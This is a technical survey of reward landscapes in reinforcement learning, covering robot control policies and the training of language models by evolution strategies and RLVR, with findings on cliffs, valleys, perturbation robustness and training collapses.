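These pictures take a lot of computation to produce. A typical one in *Cliff Diving* has 31 × 31 points with 200,000 simulated time steps at each, or 192 million steps in total. For Solaris, an Atari video game with rare rewards, the grid had 91 × 91 points with two million steps at each, or more than 16 billion in total.

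### What the learner sees

During training, a learner has far fewer samples. In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) investigated how much it misses as a result. They trained policies with PPO and with TRPO (trust region policy optimization), an older method that limits how much each update can change the policy's behaviour. The tasks came from the physics simulator MuJoCo and included teaching a humanoid to walk.

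Both algorithms estimated the gradient from about 2,000 state-action pairs, each a situation and the action the policy took in it. Ilyas and colleagues computed a reference gradient from ten million pairs and compared the estimates with it by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular and −1 for opposite. The similarity was low, and sometimes zero or negative. It was lower on harder tasks and later in training. One reason is that pairs from the same rollout aren't independent. If a good walker stays upright for 1,000 steps, 2,000 pairs come from only two rollouts.

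The policies still kept improving. A small positive average similarity can be enough, because the errors of successive updates partly cancel while their uphill components add up.

Ilyas and colleagues also plotted the return itself around a TRPO policy for the humanoid. The surface looked jagged with few rollouts per point, and good parameter settings were indistinguishable from bad ones, but it was fairly smooth with many rollouts. The jaggedness was therefore sampling noise, and the bumps would have appeared in different places if the measurement had been repeated.

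More accurate gradients don't always lead to better learning. In *Investigating the Impact of Action Representations in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Schneider, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) trained PPO on the same robot tasks with policies that set torques, speeds or positions. On a reaching task, the policies that learned better had less accurate gradients. Training with batches of 100,000 samples instead of the usual 64 didn't always help either. Schneider and colleagues suggest that the gradient is small near an optimum, so small errors can completely change its direction. They add that noise can help a learner escape a shallow local peak.

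PPO and TRPO also don't climb the return directly. They reuse a batch of data from the current policy π<sub>0</sub> for a larger step, and maximise a surrogate objective:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\pi_0}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_0(a\mid s)}\,A(s,a)\right]$$

The ratio gives more weight to actions that the new policy would take more often. At the current policy, this objective has the same gradient as the return. Further away it becomes unreliable, because the new policy would reach different states from those in the data. PPO therefore stops rewarding an increase in an action's probability beyond a limit, such as 20%.

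Ilyas and colleagues found that early in training, the surrogate objective and the return rose in roughly the same directions. Later, a step that increased the surrogate often reduced the return. With far more samples, the two matched much better for TRPO, but PPO's steps still consistently pointed towards lower reward. Schneider and colleagues also saw a striking difference between the surfaces of PPO's objective and the reward.

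A learner that sometimes steps downhill by mistake isn't strictly confined to its local peak. Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, suggest that surrogate objectives may connect regions separated by a dip in the true return. A learner could cross some valleys this way, but the surrogate doesn't favour steps that lead to a higher peak on the other side.

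### Gaits on the edge of falling

Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, removed the sampling noise and still found a rough surface. They took 600 policies for a simulated four-legged robot from training runs of PPO, TD3 and SAC. TD3 and SAC draw a random batch of stored past experience for each update. They applied 1,000 alternative single updates to each policy, starting from the same parameters and changing only the batch. They then ran each updated policy once, from the same starting position and with no randomness in its actions, so any difference in return came from the update.

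They called the results the policy's post-update return distribution and measured its lower tail:

$$\mathrm{LTP}=P\left(0\le R<\tfrac12\,\mathrm{mode}(R)\right)$$

R is the return after a random update, and the mode is its most common value. The left-tail probability (LTP) is the chance that one ordinary update leaves the policy with at most half of its usual return. The LTP was above zero for many policies and reached roughly 10% for some. Policies with the same average return could have very different tails. Results were similar for three other simulated robots.

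To see why policies failed, Rahn and colleagues compared successful and failing rollouts from the same neighbourhood. The two robots usually collected reward at almost the same rate until one of them made a misstep. A two-legged walker then fell, which ended the rollout. The HalfCheetah, a running robot whose rollouts continue after a fall, got stuck in a position that earned little, although it sometimes recovered. So the update had slightly changed a few movements that the gait depended on, rather than making the whole gait slightly worse. In one comparison of two one-legged hoppers with similar returns, the policy with the heavy tail used a curved gait that was sometimes faster but unstable, while the other hopped upright and was very stable.

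This roughness also appears when a policy is trained without reward. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) trained networks to imitate an expert walker by behaviour cloning, which is ordinary training on fixed examples. The loss measures how far the network's action is from the expert's in each recorded situation. Conditions were about as easy as possible, with 1,000 expert rollouts of 1,000 steps each, no randomness in the simulator or the policies, and a network large enough to represent the expert. The imitation loss fell smoothly, but the reward swung widely, even from one update to the next. Around a single good policy, the loss was nearly linear in the parameters, while the reward looked fractal.

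Block and colleagues attribute the swings to feedback, which lets a small error in one action grow over the following steps until the robot falls. The loss doesn't reflect this growth because it scores each action in a situation the expert reached. In 278 experimental variations, neither different architectures, standard regularisation nor unlimited fresh expert data stopped the swings. Much larger batches and a rapidly shrinking step size helped but slowed training. Averaging the parameters over recent updates worked about as well and added almost no overhead.

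Training on fixed data and training on reward therefore differ partly in which measurement of the same network they use. Each network had a smooth loss, which the imitation learner followed, and a rough return, which a reinforcement learner has to learn from.

### Why one surface looks smooth and another rough

Ilyas and colleagues found a fairly smooth return landscape once they used enough samples, while Rahn and colleagues found a rough one without any sampling noise. The results are compatible because Ilyas and colleagues measured the average return of a policy that chooses its actions partly at random, and Rahn and colleagues measured the return of a deterministic policy from one starting position.

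Suppose a walker earns 5,000 if it stays upright and 500 if it falls, and an update raises its chance of falling from 2% to 3%. The average return drops from 4,910 to 4,865, a change of less than 1%. But from a fixed starting position where the update makes the walker fall, the return drops from 5,000 to 500. Averaging smooths these sharp drops into a gentle slope, as expected from the theory of smoothing by action noise. Once engineers remove the randomness, however, the policy's performance depends on the rough surface.

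Ahmed and colleagues tested the effect of randomness by fixing the standard deviation σ of the noise in a policy's actions. On the one-legged hopper and the two-legged walker, policies trained with more noise learned faster, and their final reward, measured without the noise, was two to eight times that of policies trained with σ = 0.1. At σ = 1, the best step size was ten times larger than at σ = 0.1.

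They also examined one poor hopper policy in detail. Without noise, the return curved downwards in about 85% of random directions, which made the policy look like a local peak. At σ = 1, almost all of this curvature was too small to distinguish from measurement error, and the return rose all the way along a straight line to a much better policy, so noise had removed a barrier at least along that line. Noise didn't remove the barrier between every pair of policies, and on the HalfCheetah it made little difference to the surface or the final reward. Ahmed and colleagues point out that they would have drawn a different conclusion if they had studied only the other two robots.

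### Cliffs and flat ground

Some sharp drops in reward remain even after averaging over many rollouts. Sullivan and colleagues mapped the reward around PPO policies in 27 popular environments: five simple control problems, ten MuJoCo tasks and 12 Atari games. In the simple control problems, the high-reward region was broad and often filled most of the plot. When the task was to balance a pole on a cart, this region was a wide plateau at the maximum reward. Such a plateau is harmless because the learner has nothing left to gain.

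The landscapes for Atari games with rare rewards looked very different. Large areas were flat, and much of the rest was noisy. In Private Eye, a wide region of zero reward separated the trained policy from a distant and much higher peak. In Montezuma's Revenge, Solaris and Venture, policies with higher rewards lay close to the trained ones, but training hadn't found them. Some of these features may not be real. In Montezuma's Revenge, the standard error of the reward estimates was on average 65% of the reward, so many bumps in that plot could be noise.

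Random directions are almost perpendicular to the gradient, so measuring the return along them reveals little about what a learner will encounter. Sullivan and colleagues therefore took policies from many stages of training, estimated the gradient at each from a million time steps, and measured the return along it. In almost every environment, the return along some of these lines stayed level or rose briefly, then dropped sharply. They classed a drop as a cliff if the return fell by at least half within a short fixed distance and by at least a quarter of the environment's overall range.

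Whether a slope looks like a cliff depends on the scale of the axis, so they also tested whether cliffs affect training. They chose 12 policies that faced a cliff and 12 that didn't, and trained each for a few updates with PPO or with A2C (advantage actor-critic), a simpler policy gradient method that doesn't limit changes to the policy. Across eight combinations of settings, the average changes in reward were:

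| Algorithm | Policies facing a cliff | Other policies |
|---|---|---|
| A2C | −8.5% to −0.3% | −0.3% to +4.4% |
| PPO | −0.2% to +0.1% | −0.4% to +0.4% |

A2C lost reward at the cliffs under all eight combinations and gained elsewhere under seven. Sullivan and colleagues see this as support for the popular view that PPO works well because it avoids cliffs. But PPO hardly improved the other policies either, so it may have avoided the cliffs only because it barely changed the policies at all. Many of the settings were also deliberately far from optimal, and the experiment doesn't show how often cliffs matter in well-tuned training.

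Unlike a valley, a cliff need not be followed by a rise in return. It can still end a learner's progress if the policy lands on a plateau.

### Valleys between separate runs

To look for valleys, Rahn and colleagues measured the return along straight lines between trained policies. If θ<sub>1</sub> and θ<sub>2</sub> are the two sets of parameters, the points on the line are

$$\theta(\alpha)=\alpha\,\theta_1+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_2,\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1$$

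The line between two policies from different training runs crossed wide regions of very low return. If the policies came from the same run, the line usually crossed no valley, even when at least 100,000 updates separated them and one was far less stable than the other.

A larger test in every robot environment used 500 pairs of policies from the same run and 500 pairs from different runs, with 100 intermediate points per pair. Rahn and colleagues counted how often the average return after small random perturbations fell below 10% of the worse policy's return. This was common between policies from different runs but almost never happened between policies from the same run. The same was true in four Atari games. Rahn and colleagues suggest that each run specialises in one family of behaviours and stays within a single basin, a connected region of good policies.

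A valley on the straight line between two policies doesn't prove that they are on separate peaks, because there may be a path around it. The two policies may even behave identically. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Robot Fleet Learning via Policy Merging* that swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, leaves a network's output unchanged. The robot policies in Rahn's experiment had two hidden layers of 256 units, so each had more than 10<sup>1,000</sup> equivalent arrangements. The line from a policy to a reshuffled copy of itself can cross a deep valley, because halfway along it each unit is an average of two unrelated ones.

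Networks trained on fixed data give the same result. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), straight lines between independently trained networks often meet a severe barrier even when a curved path avoids it. If the networks share the early part of their training, or if researchers first match up their units, a straight line often avoids the barrier too. Policies from one run share their early training, so one would expect the contrast Rahn and colleagues found even if reinforcement learning had no special problem with valleys. A shared starting point probably also helps explain why *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) found no significant barrier between language models fine-tuned with two different algorithms.

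Ahmed and colleagues studied a gridworld small enough to compare with the theorems. An agent starts in the top left corner of a 5 × 5 grid and can go right to one reward or down to another of a different size. The policy is a table with separate probabilities for each square, and the learner follows the exact gradient. About 25% of random starting policies nevertheless led to the smaller reward. The straight line between the two solutions crossed a sharp valley.

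That valley arises because, if one policy always goes right and the other always goes down, with equally strong preferences, the policy halfway between them chooses at random in every square. It reaches a reward only if it makes four identical moves in a row, which happens one time in eight. But the theorem about connected superlevel sets covers small problems like this one, so there must be a path around the valley. Starting from the policy that goes right, the agent can first learn to keep going down in squares it almost never visits, which barely lowers its return, and then go down from the start more and more often.

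The runs that ended at the smaller reward were therefore on what this report calls a plateau. Ahmed and colleagues found a negligible gradient and only slight curvature there. When they added a bonus for randomness to the reward and gradually reduced it during training, every run found the larger reward. The bonus gave the flat region a slope that the learner could follow.

An apparent peak in a two-dimensional picture is weak evidence of a real one, for similar reasons. Suppose the return has no slope at a point, and curves upwards along 1% of the independent directions and downwards along the rest, by similar amounts. A random direction combines all of these, so the picture will almost certainly show a peak, even though a learner could escape along many directions. Pictures also leave out how the data change as the policy does, and Schneider and colleagues found that pictures don't always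 explain performance. On the reaching task, the version with the most rugged objective learned poorly, as one might expect. On a walking task, two versions had very similar surfaces, but one learned significantly better.

A line without a valley is more informative than a line with one, since it proves that a route exists. Some of the lines within a run led from an unstable policy to a stable one with a similar return, but ordinary training would not necessarily follow them. Rahn and colleagues also left open whether barriers separate current policies from significantly better behaviours. That case matters most for the valley problem, because a learner loses no return by failing to cross a valley between two equally good gaits.

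### Finding smoother ground

If policies with equal returns can have such different surroundings, a learner might be able to choose those with smoother surroundings. Rahn and colleagues tried this by testing each proposed update. They applied a sample of further updates to the new policy, averaged the worst of the resulting returns, and rejected the proposal if this average was too low compared with the old policy's. After only 40 gradient steps, the chance of a collapse had fallen more than under ordinary TD3. However, the method requires many extra rollouts for every update.

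A cheaper method comes from Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*. PPO normally trains a second network, the critic, to predict the average return from each state. Jabs and colleagues made it predict the whole distribution of returns, and reduced the advantage in states where this distribution had a high kurtosis, a measure of how heavy its tails are. This discourages the policy from entering situations with occasional extreme outcomes. They trained ten policies per method on each of four robots and measured the standard deviation of the return after single updates:

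| Robot | PPO | Rejecting bad updates | Critic predicts distribution | Same critic, with kurtosis penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (four legs) | 106 | 89 | 94 | 77 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 234 | 207 | 234 | 58 |
| Walker2D (two legs) | 799 | 643 | 1,246 | 196 |
| HalfCheetah | 265 | 370 | 313 | 413 |

The penalty reduced the spread by about 75% for the hopper and the walker, with comparable returns. The distributional critic alone didn't have this effect, so the improvement came from the penalty. Much of the ruggedness around PPO's policies is therefore avoidable on these tasks. The HalfCheetah is again an exception, because every alternative increased its spread. Jabs and colleagues observe that PPO's ordinary critic tracks the return best on this robot, and suggest that the penalty helps when the critic is unreliable, though four robots are too few to establish that.

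The newest measurements compare policy gradients with methods modelled on evolution. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues, 2026) compares PPO, a policy-gradient method, with evolution strategies (ES) and a genetic algorithm on tasks that changed repeatedly during each run. ES makes many randomly perturbed copies of a network's parameters, scores each copy and moves the network towards the copies that did well. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of the best networks and mutates them.

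To measure how much noise a solution tolerates, Nisioti and colleagues added random noise to each layer, scaled to the size of its weights, and increased it until half of the perturbed policies no longer solved the task. Across 13 settings with simple control and navigation tasks, the solutions found by ES typically tolerated 3.9 times as much noise as those found by PPO. With other definitions of failure, the ratio was between 2.2 and 5.7. ES solutions tolerate more noise because ES maximises the average return of perturbed copies, so a solution that fails under small perturbations scores badly. PPO mainly adds randomness to actions and never evaluates perturbed parameters.

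On physics puzzles that required a network with more than a million parameters, however, ES and PPO solutions were about equally robust. On the HalfCheetah, PPO and its variants reached higher returns than either evolutionary method. Nisioti and colleagues attribute this to narrow peaks that gradient steps can climb but ES smooths over. The repeated changes of task may also have affected PPO's solutions, so the ratios may not apply to training on a single task.

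Nisioti and colleagues also checked whether random directions are representative of the return landscape around PPO policies. They moved each policy in the direction that training on the next task later took it, and in random directions by the same distance. PPO policies typically lost the ability to do their old task at the same distance in both cases. Sullivan and colleagues, however, found some cliffs that were much steeper along the gradient than in random directions. These results may not conflict, because a single gradient step and the net movement over thousands of updates can point in very different directions, and the two studies scaled their directions differently.

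To study valleys directly, Nisioti and colleagues built an artificial two-parameter landscape with ripples that formed a grid of local peaks. Two tasks alternated, and the best solution was a peak they shared. With narrow perturbations, ES stopped at the first local peak because none of its samples reached past the valley. At an intermediate width, it crossed the valleys and stayed on the shared peak. With very wide perturbations, it still reached that peak but ended there in only 4 of 24 runs, because it averaged the peak with its surroundings. The genetic algorithm succeeded at every width above a minimum. It needed only one mutant to land on higher ground, however unlikely the jump, because selection then kept that mutant.

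That advantage disappeared in higher dimensions. In a version with 128 parameters, Nisioti and colleagues varied how many of them the ripples affected. The extra ripples made random steps more harmful without blocking the way to the shared peak. When the deepest ripples affected four parameters, both methods succeeded in all 24 runs. With 16, the genetic algorithm always failed and ES always succeeded, and with 64 both always failed. The total number of parameters made no difference by itself. A single mutation almost never avoids damage in many directions at once, but ES doesn't depend on any one good sample because it averages over all of them. Nisioti and colleagues haven't shown that real policies have landscapes like this.

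In their actual control tasks, the clearest case of a learner getting stuck was on a plateau. When they reversed the meaning of the actions in two of the tasks, ES learned only one of the two versions. All its perturbed copies scored almost the same after the switch, so the scores gave it no direction for improvement. PPO got stuck in the same way on the task in which an underpowered car must reach the top of a hill. Only the genetic algorithm fully learned both versions of both tasks. Its population was much more spread out, which made it more likely that some member could already solve the new version.

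## Measurements of the reward landscape around language models

Rahn and colleagues found that a single ordinary update can make a simulated robot fall over, even when its average return before the update was good. A language model might have even more ways to fail, because it has billions of parameters and writes thousands of tokens per rollout, but it also starts reinforcement learning with most of its abilities already in place. Changing the model's parameters at random and measuring the reward is one way to find out how rugged the landscape around it is.

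### Training by random perturbation

Until recently, researchers thought evolution strategies (ES) were hopeless for large language models. Earlier versions scored 10,000 or more perturbed copies per update to train networks with at most a few million parameters. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2026; first released in September 2025) trained models with up to 8 billion parameters using 30 copies per update.

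Each update begins by drawing N noise vectors ε<sub>i</sub>, with one normally distributed entry for every parameter of the model. Adding σε<sub>i</sub> to the current parameters θ<sub>t</sub> gives N copies, where σ sets the size of the perturbation. Each copy answers the training problems and always picks its most probable token, so its reward R<sub>i</sub> depends only on its parameters. The parent model then moves by a weighted average of the noise vectors:

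$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}Z_i\,\varepsilon_i,\qquad Z_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

A copy that scores above average pulls the parent towards it, and one that scores below average pushes the parent away. The weights Z<sub>i</sub> resemble the advantages in GRPO, except that each belongs to a whole model instead of a single rollout. Qiu and colleagues used N = 30, σ = 0.001 and a step size α of 0.0005 for every model on Countdown, a task in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. They compared ES with several versions of PPO and GRPO, and searched for the best settings of those methods for each model separately:

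| Model | Before training | Best policy gradient result | ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.1% | 13.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.7% | 31.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.0% | 43.8% | 60.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2% | 57.5% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.4% | 14.9% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.2% | 47.8% | 51.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

Most of the gap between ES and GRPO on the smallest model came from the implementation of GRPO. In the first version of the paper, PPO and GRPO reached only 0.3% on that model, and Qiu and colleagues made the stronger claim that a weak model can't find better actions to learn from, whereas ES can change the model itself. In this report's terms, that would mean ES had crossed a plateau that stopped policy gradients. The revised version of February 2026 added other implementations of GRPO, which reached 13% or more on the same model. A Cognizant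 post about the same work, *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2026), reports that ES also improved results on Sudoku and on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI.

Qiu and colleagues suggested that rewards for final answers make the landscape jagged and that ES smooths it, but they had no direct evidence for this. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cho and Han, 2026) notes that the average return over perturbed copies of the model, which ES maximizes, is smooth even if the return itself is discontinuous.

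Cho and Han also showed that far fewer than 30 copies can be enough. They made perturbed copies of a model in pairs, adding a noise vector to one copy and subtracting it from the other. A pair gives no information if both copies solve the same number of problems. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters and batches of 16 grade-school maths problems, 19% of pairs were uninformative, so two pairs would both be uninformative less than 4% of the time. Yet training with two pairs collapsed, because standardising the rewards turns any two different numbers into the same pair of opposite values, so a negligible difference produced a full-sized step. Without standardisation, accuracy improved steadily to about 55%. A model with 0.5 billion parameters didn't collapse on these problems, but it didn't improve either.

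### Better models close to a pretrained one

These results suggest that good directions are common around a pretrained model. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, measured how common by asking how often a single random perturbation improves a model without any training. They defined the solution density as

$$\delta(m)=P\big[s(\theta+\epsilon)\ge s(\theta)+m\big]$$

where s is the score on a task, m is the required improvement and ε is normally distributed noise, here with a standard deviation of 0.005 per parameter. They applied 1,000 perturbations to each of several Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. The density rose with every increase in model size, and did so for several values of m, including an improvement of 5 percentage points. On some tasks, most random perturbations made the model better. Around small models, improvements were rare.

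Gan and Isola describe small models as sitting on local maxima and large ones as sitting in an accuracy "valley" with higher ground nearby. Their valley is a low starting point with many ways up, which helps a learner, rather than a barrier between two peaks. The local maxima of small models are as doubtful as the apparent peaks in pictures of robot policies, since both ES and GRPO improved the smallest Qwen model on Countdown.

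The improved copies were specialists, and a perturbation that helped most with one task often hurt another. Gan and Isola ranked 500 perturbations on each of seven tasks, including maths, programming, chemistry and story writing, and found that the rankings were less alike for larger models. To exploit this variety, they tried thousands of perturbations, kept the best 50 and combined those models' answers by vote. With 2,000 perturbations, the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 3 reached 70% on Countdown after 3.2 minutes on a large cluster.

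In most comparisons with equal training compute, this method matched or beat PPO, GRPO and ES. But it had 50 votes per question, while models trained by PPO and GRPO usually answered once. When PPO, GRPO and ES also had 50 votes, all three reached about 79% on Countdown. The single best perturbation on its own did substantially worse than the vote.

Many of the gains also came from formatting. On grade-school maths, the vote brought a 3-billion-parameter model to 86.7%. For 19.0% of the problems, the original model had already found the right answer but had written it in a format that the checker rejected. Another 12.3% were problems that the original model had got wrong and the vote got right. Formatting therefore accounted for about three fifths of the newly accepted answers, and Gan and Isola found that it accounted for a large part of GRPO's gains as well.

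The variety of the pretraining data seems to matter. Gan and Isola ran a miniature version of the experiment in which they trained small networks to continue simple curves and then perturbed them. A network trained on waves, lines and several other shapes produced many different continuations, some close to the test curve. Perturbing an untrained network had almost no effect on the shape of its output. Random guessing also failed on untrained language models and on GPT-2, a 2019 model with about 0.1 billion parameters. The gains for larger models levelled off as the number of perturbations grew. Gan and Isola think further progress may require leaving the neighbourhood of the pretrained model, and that good solutions may be rare again outside it.

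### A parent that beats all its copies

During ES training, improved copies become rare much sooner. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) recorded what share of the copies at each update scored higher than their parent. The share was sizeable at first, but partway through training it fell to zero and stayed near it, even though the parent kept improving. This happened with two language models of 7 billion parameters and with an image classifier of only 60,000.

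To find out why, they saved the Qwen2.5 7B model after every 100 updates on Countdown and on a small version of Sudoku. They made 300 perturbed copies of each saved model, at nine perturbation sizes from σ = 0.0001 to σ = 0.002, and scored every copy on the same 800 problems. Around the original model, larger perturbations spread the scores out but hardly changed their average. After 100 updates, larger perturbations consistently lowered the average. After 500 updates on Sudoku, copies perturbed at the usual size, σ = 0.001, scored several standard deviations below the unperturbed model.

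The copies do badly because the return curves downwards in many directions around a trained model. In a space of 7 billion dimensions, a random perturbation is almost perpendicular to the gradient, so it moves the model almost entirely in directions that bring no improvement, and the curvature in those directions lowers the return. The drop is about the same for every copy because random perturbations in so many dimensions have almost exactly the same length.

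Since all copies lose about equally, the differences between them still carry information about which directions lead uphill. Dailey and colleagues checked this by comparing the scores of the same 300 directions at different perturbation sizes. The scores were positively correlated in most cases, even between small perturbations and ones so large that every copy was worse than the parent. A direction that did relatively well at a harmful distance therefore tended to do well close to the parent too.

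Averaging then removes much of the useless movement. If the slope is constant, an update moves the parent a distance α uphill on average, however many copies there are. The sideways movement has a typical length of

$$\alpha\sqrt{\frac{d-1}{N}}$$

where d is the number of parameters. With 7 billion parameters and 30 copies, that is still about 15,000 times the uphill movement. But with the values of α and σ used here, the whole update is about 11 times shorter than a perturbation. The loss from curvature grows with the square of the distance, so the update loses only about 1/120 as much as a copy does. Dailey and colleagues also tried moving a similarly small distance towards the best of the 30 copies and ignoring the others. The model improved, but clearly less than with the weighted average.

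Perturbations of 0.0001 or 0.00025 were small enough for some copies to beat their parent, yet training with them made much less progress. A plot of accuracy along a random line through the parameters suggests why. The curve has many small, abrupt jumps over distances far shorter than a normal perturbation. Each copy always chooses its most probable token, so a tiny change in the parameters can flip an answer from right to wrong. Small perturbations can't distinguish the slope from these jumps, while very large ones run into too much curvature. In a simplified model of the landscape, the best size is

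$$\sigma_*=\left(\frac{2\,\sigma_\xi^2}{\mathrm{tr}(Q^2)}\right)^{1/4}$$

where σ<sub>ξ</sub> is the typical size of the jumps and tr(Q<sup>2</sup>) measures the total curvature.

The reward landscape around a language model is also rough at a fine scale when the model has no randomness, but the jumps in reward are smaller than for a robot. A walking robot that falls loses most of its return, while changing one answer out of 800 from right to wrong lowers accuracy by only an eighth of a percentage point. At the scale of an ES perturbation, the landscape still has a usable slope.

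So a parent isn't necessarily at a local peak when all 30 random changes make it worse. The parent also doesn't cross a valley in these runs, because only the copies have lower rewards and the parent never moves to their positions.

### Nearly straight paths

Random perturbations test directions that a policy gradient learner may never take, so researchers have also tracked the parameters during RLVR itself. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, fitted a straight line to each weight's value over training and measured the fit by R<sup>2</sup>, the share of the weight's variation that the line accounts for. In the main run, more than 70% of the weights had an R<sup>2</sup> above 0.7. When the same starting model underwent ordinary training on examples, the values centred on about 0.4.

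A value of 0.7 is weaker evidence of a trend than it seems, because even a pure random walk looks somewhat like a trend, with an average R<sup>2</sup> of about 0.44. The RLVR weights are still well above that, and the pattern held in 13 settings with models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and three training algorithms. Tiny changes don't explain it either, since the average was above 0.7 even for weights that changed by more than 5%.

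Wang and colleagues attribute the straight paths to the noisiness of the reward. Because all tokens in a rollout share one advantage, GRPO penalises a correct step if a later mistake spoils the answer. Over many rollouts these errors cancel out, and what remains is a steady push towards patterns that are frequent in successful solutions. On the assumption that the model stays close to its starting point, they prove that the GRPO gradient remains close to

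$$\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}\;v_R$$

where p is the current success rate and v<sub>R</sub> is the average gradient of the log-probability of the base model's own successful rollouts. The direction of training is then fixed by what the base model could already do. The factor in front is between 0.5 and 2 for success rates from 20% to 80%, but at a success rate of one in 10,000 it is only 0.01. A nearly constant speed along a straight path therefore requires a model that already succeeds fairly often.

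Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, used this regularity to predict the outcome of training. They recorded how far each weight matrix had moved from its original value at every step, and found the single direction that best accounted for the movement. The full path was curved, but the distance travelled along this one direction grew almost perfectly linearly, with an R<sup>2</sup> above 0.98 for most matrices. They estimated the direction from the first 15–20% of training and extended the line to the final step. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the predicted models scored almost the same as fully trained ones:

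| Model | Before training | Full RLVR | Predicted from early training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 48.2% | 71.5% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3 4B Base | 64.0% | 85.5% | 85.6% |
| Qwen3 8B Base | 73.9% | 88.5% | 87.4% |

Adding more directions made the predictions slightly worse, probably because the extra directions contained mostly noise. But much of the learning was over by the time the prediction started, which may be partly why the path was easy to extend. For the smallest model, Wei and colleagues used the first 75 of 500 steps, and their prediction for step 100 already scored 67.8%, or 84% of the way to the final result.

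A landscape can have valleys even if reward rises along a straight path through it. In the earlier example of checking and revising, the model that lost both habits improved all the way to its final return of 1.

*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* shows that ES and GRPO can reach similar accuracy through very different parameter changes. Starting from the same 4-billion-parameter model, ES reached 75.1% on Countdown and GRPO 74.5%. The ES solution was 87 times as far from the original model as the GRPO solution, in an almost perpendicular direction. After training on three more tasks in sequence, it was 94 times as far. GRPO left about 88% of the parameters practically unchanged, while ES left only 2–4% so.

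Nearly all of the extra distance was aimless. If the perturbations had nothing to do with the reward, T updates would move the parameters a distance of about

$$\alpha\sqrt{\frac{dT}{N}}$$

For 100 updates with α = 0.00075, 4 billion parameters and 30 copies, this gives a distance of 87, and the measured distance was 87.28. This drift did little harm on Countdown because the reward there is almost flat in most directions, but it did more harm to other abilities. After training on all four tasks, the ES model's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had dropped from 77.5% to 73.8%, while the GRPO model's had risen slightly to 78.3%. Accuracy on the trained task climbed steeply along the direction GRPO had found, then fell soon after the point where training had stopped.

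### Sudden collapses

Despite this benign landscape, RLVR runs sometimes collapse. The reward rises for hundreds of steps and then drops, occasionally to zero. One cause is that developers usually generate rollouts with one program, built for speed, and compute the gradient with another. Both programs load the same parameters, but they add numbers in different orders and round intermediate results, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The update therefore uses rollouts from one policy to adjust a slightly different one.

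*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) tested whether this mismatch alone can cause a collapse by introducing rollout software that reproduces the training program's probabilities exactly. With ordinary software, the training reward of a 30-billion-parameter model trained by a simple policy gradient fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280. With the exact software, the reward kept rising and reached 0.753. The reward of a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO stayed at about 0.93 with the exact software. In one of two common setups with ordinary software, it fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 over 650 steps, partly recovered, and then dropped to nearly zero after step 1,665.

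These collapses came from updates that pointed the wrong way. They weren't caused by a cliff that any learner would have met, since the task and reward were the same in each comparison. In the first ten steps of another run with ordinary software, 17.3% of the sampled tokens changed in probability in the opposite direction to their advantage, compared with none with the exact software. The errors also took hundreds of steps to cause a collapse, whereas single updates made Rahn's robots fall.

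The average difference between the probabilities that the rollout and training programs give a token is tiny, but it can be large for a few tokens. *LongCat-Next* (2026), a report on a model that handles text, images and sound, describes collapses triggered by a few tokens in a sequence, or even one. The rollout program might give such a token a probability above 0.4 and the training program only 0.01, while the probabilities of the other tokens in the sequence differed by about 0.001. Strict filtering kept these sequences out of training.

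Real ruggedness may also contribute to the collapses. In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model that collapsed at around step 300, just as the mismatch began to grow. A learning rate ten times smaller kept the mismatch low. If rounding were the only cause, the size of the updates shouldn't have mattered. Zhang and colleagues suspect that training moves the model into a sharper region, where the same rounding errors have larger effects, though they didn't measure the curvature directly.

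Errors also accumulated more in longer responses. The average response length jumped from 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 around step 100. Zhang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the gradient error that grows with the square of the length, so tripling the length raises the limit ninefold. When they used the jump in length to time the start of learning rate reduction, training became stable and reached a higher peak. This is compatible with the success of the exact software, because rounding could cause the errors and the landscape could determine how much harm they do.

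The mismatch remains a problem in the largest published runs. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, trained a trillion-parameter model and had to correct for the difference between the two programs at every update. Partway through, they also retrained the original model on shortened versions of its best solutions, in part to clear the accumulated mismatch.

A better policy may still lie ahead when training collapses. Wang and colleagues extrapolated the trends in token probabilities from before a collapse, and the resulting policy outperformed the models that training produced. But they extrapolated the outputs, not the parameters, so the result doesn't prove that a smooth path through the parameters led to that policy.

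### Between separate solutions

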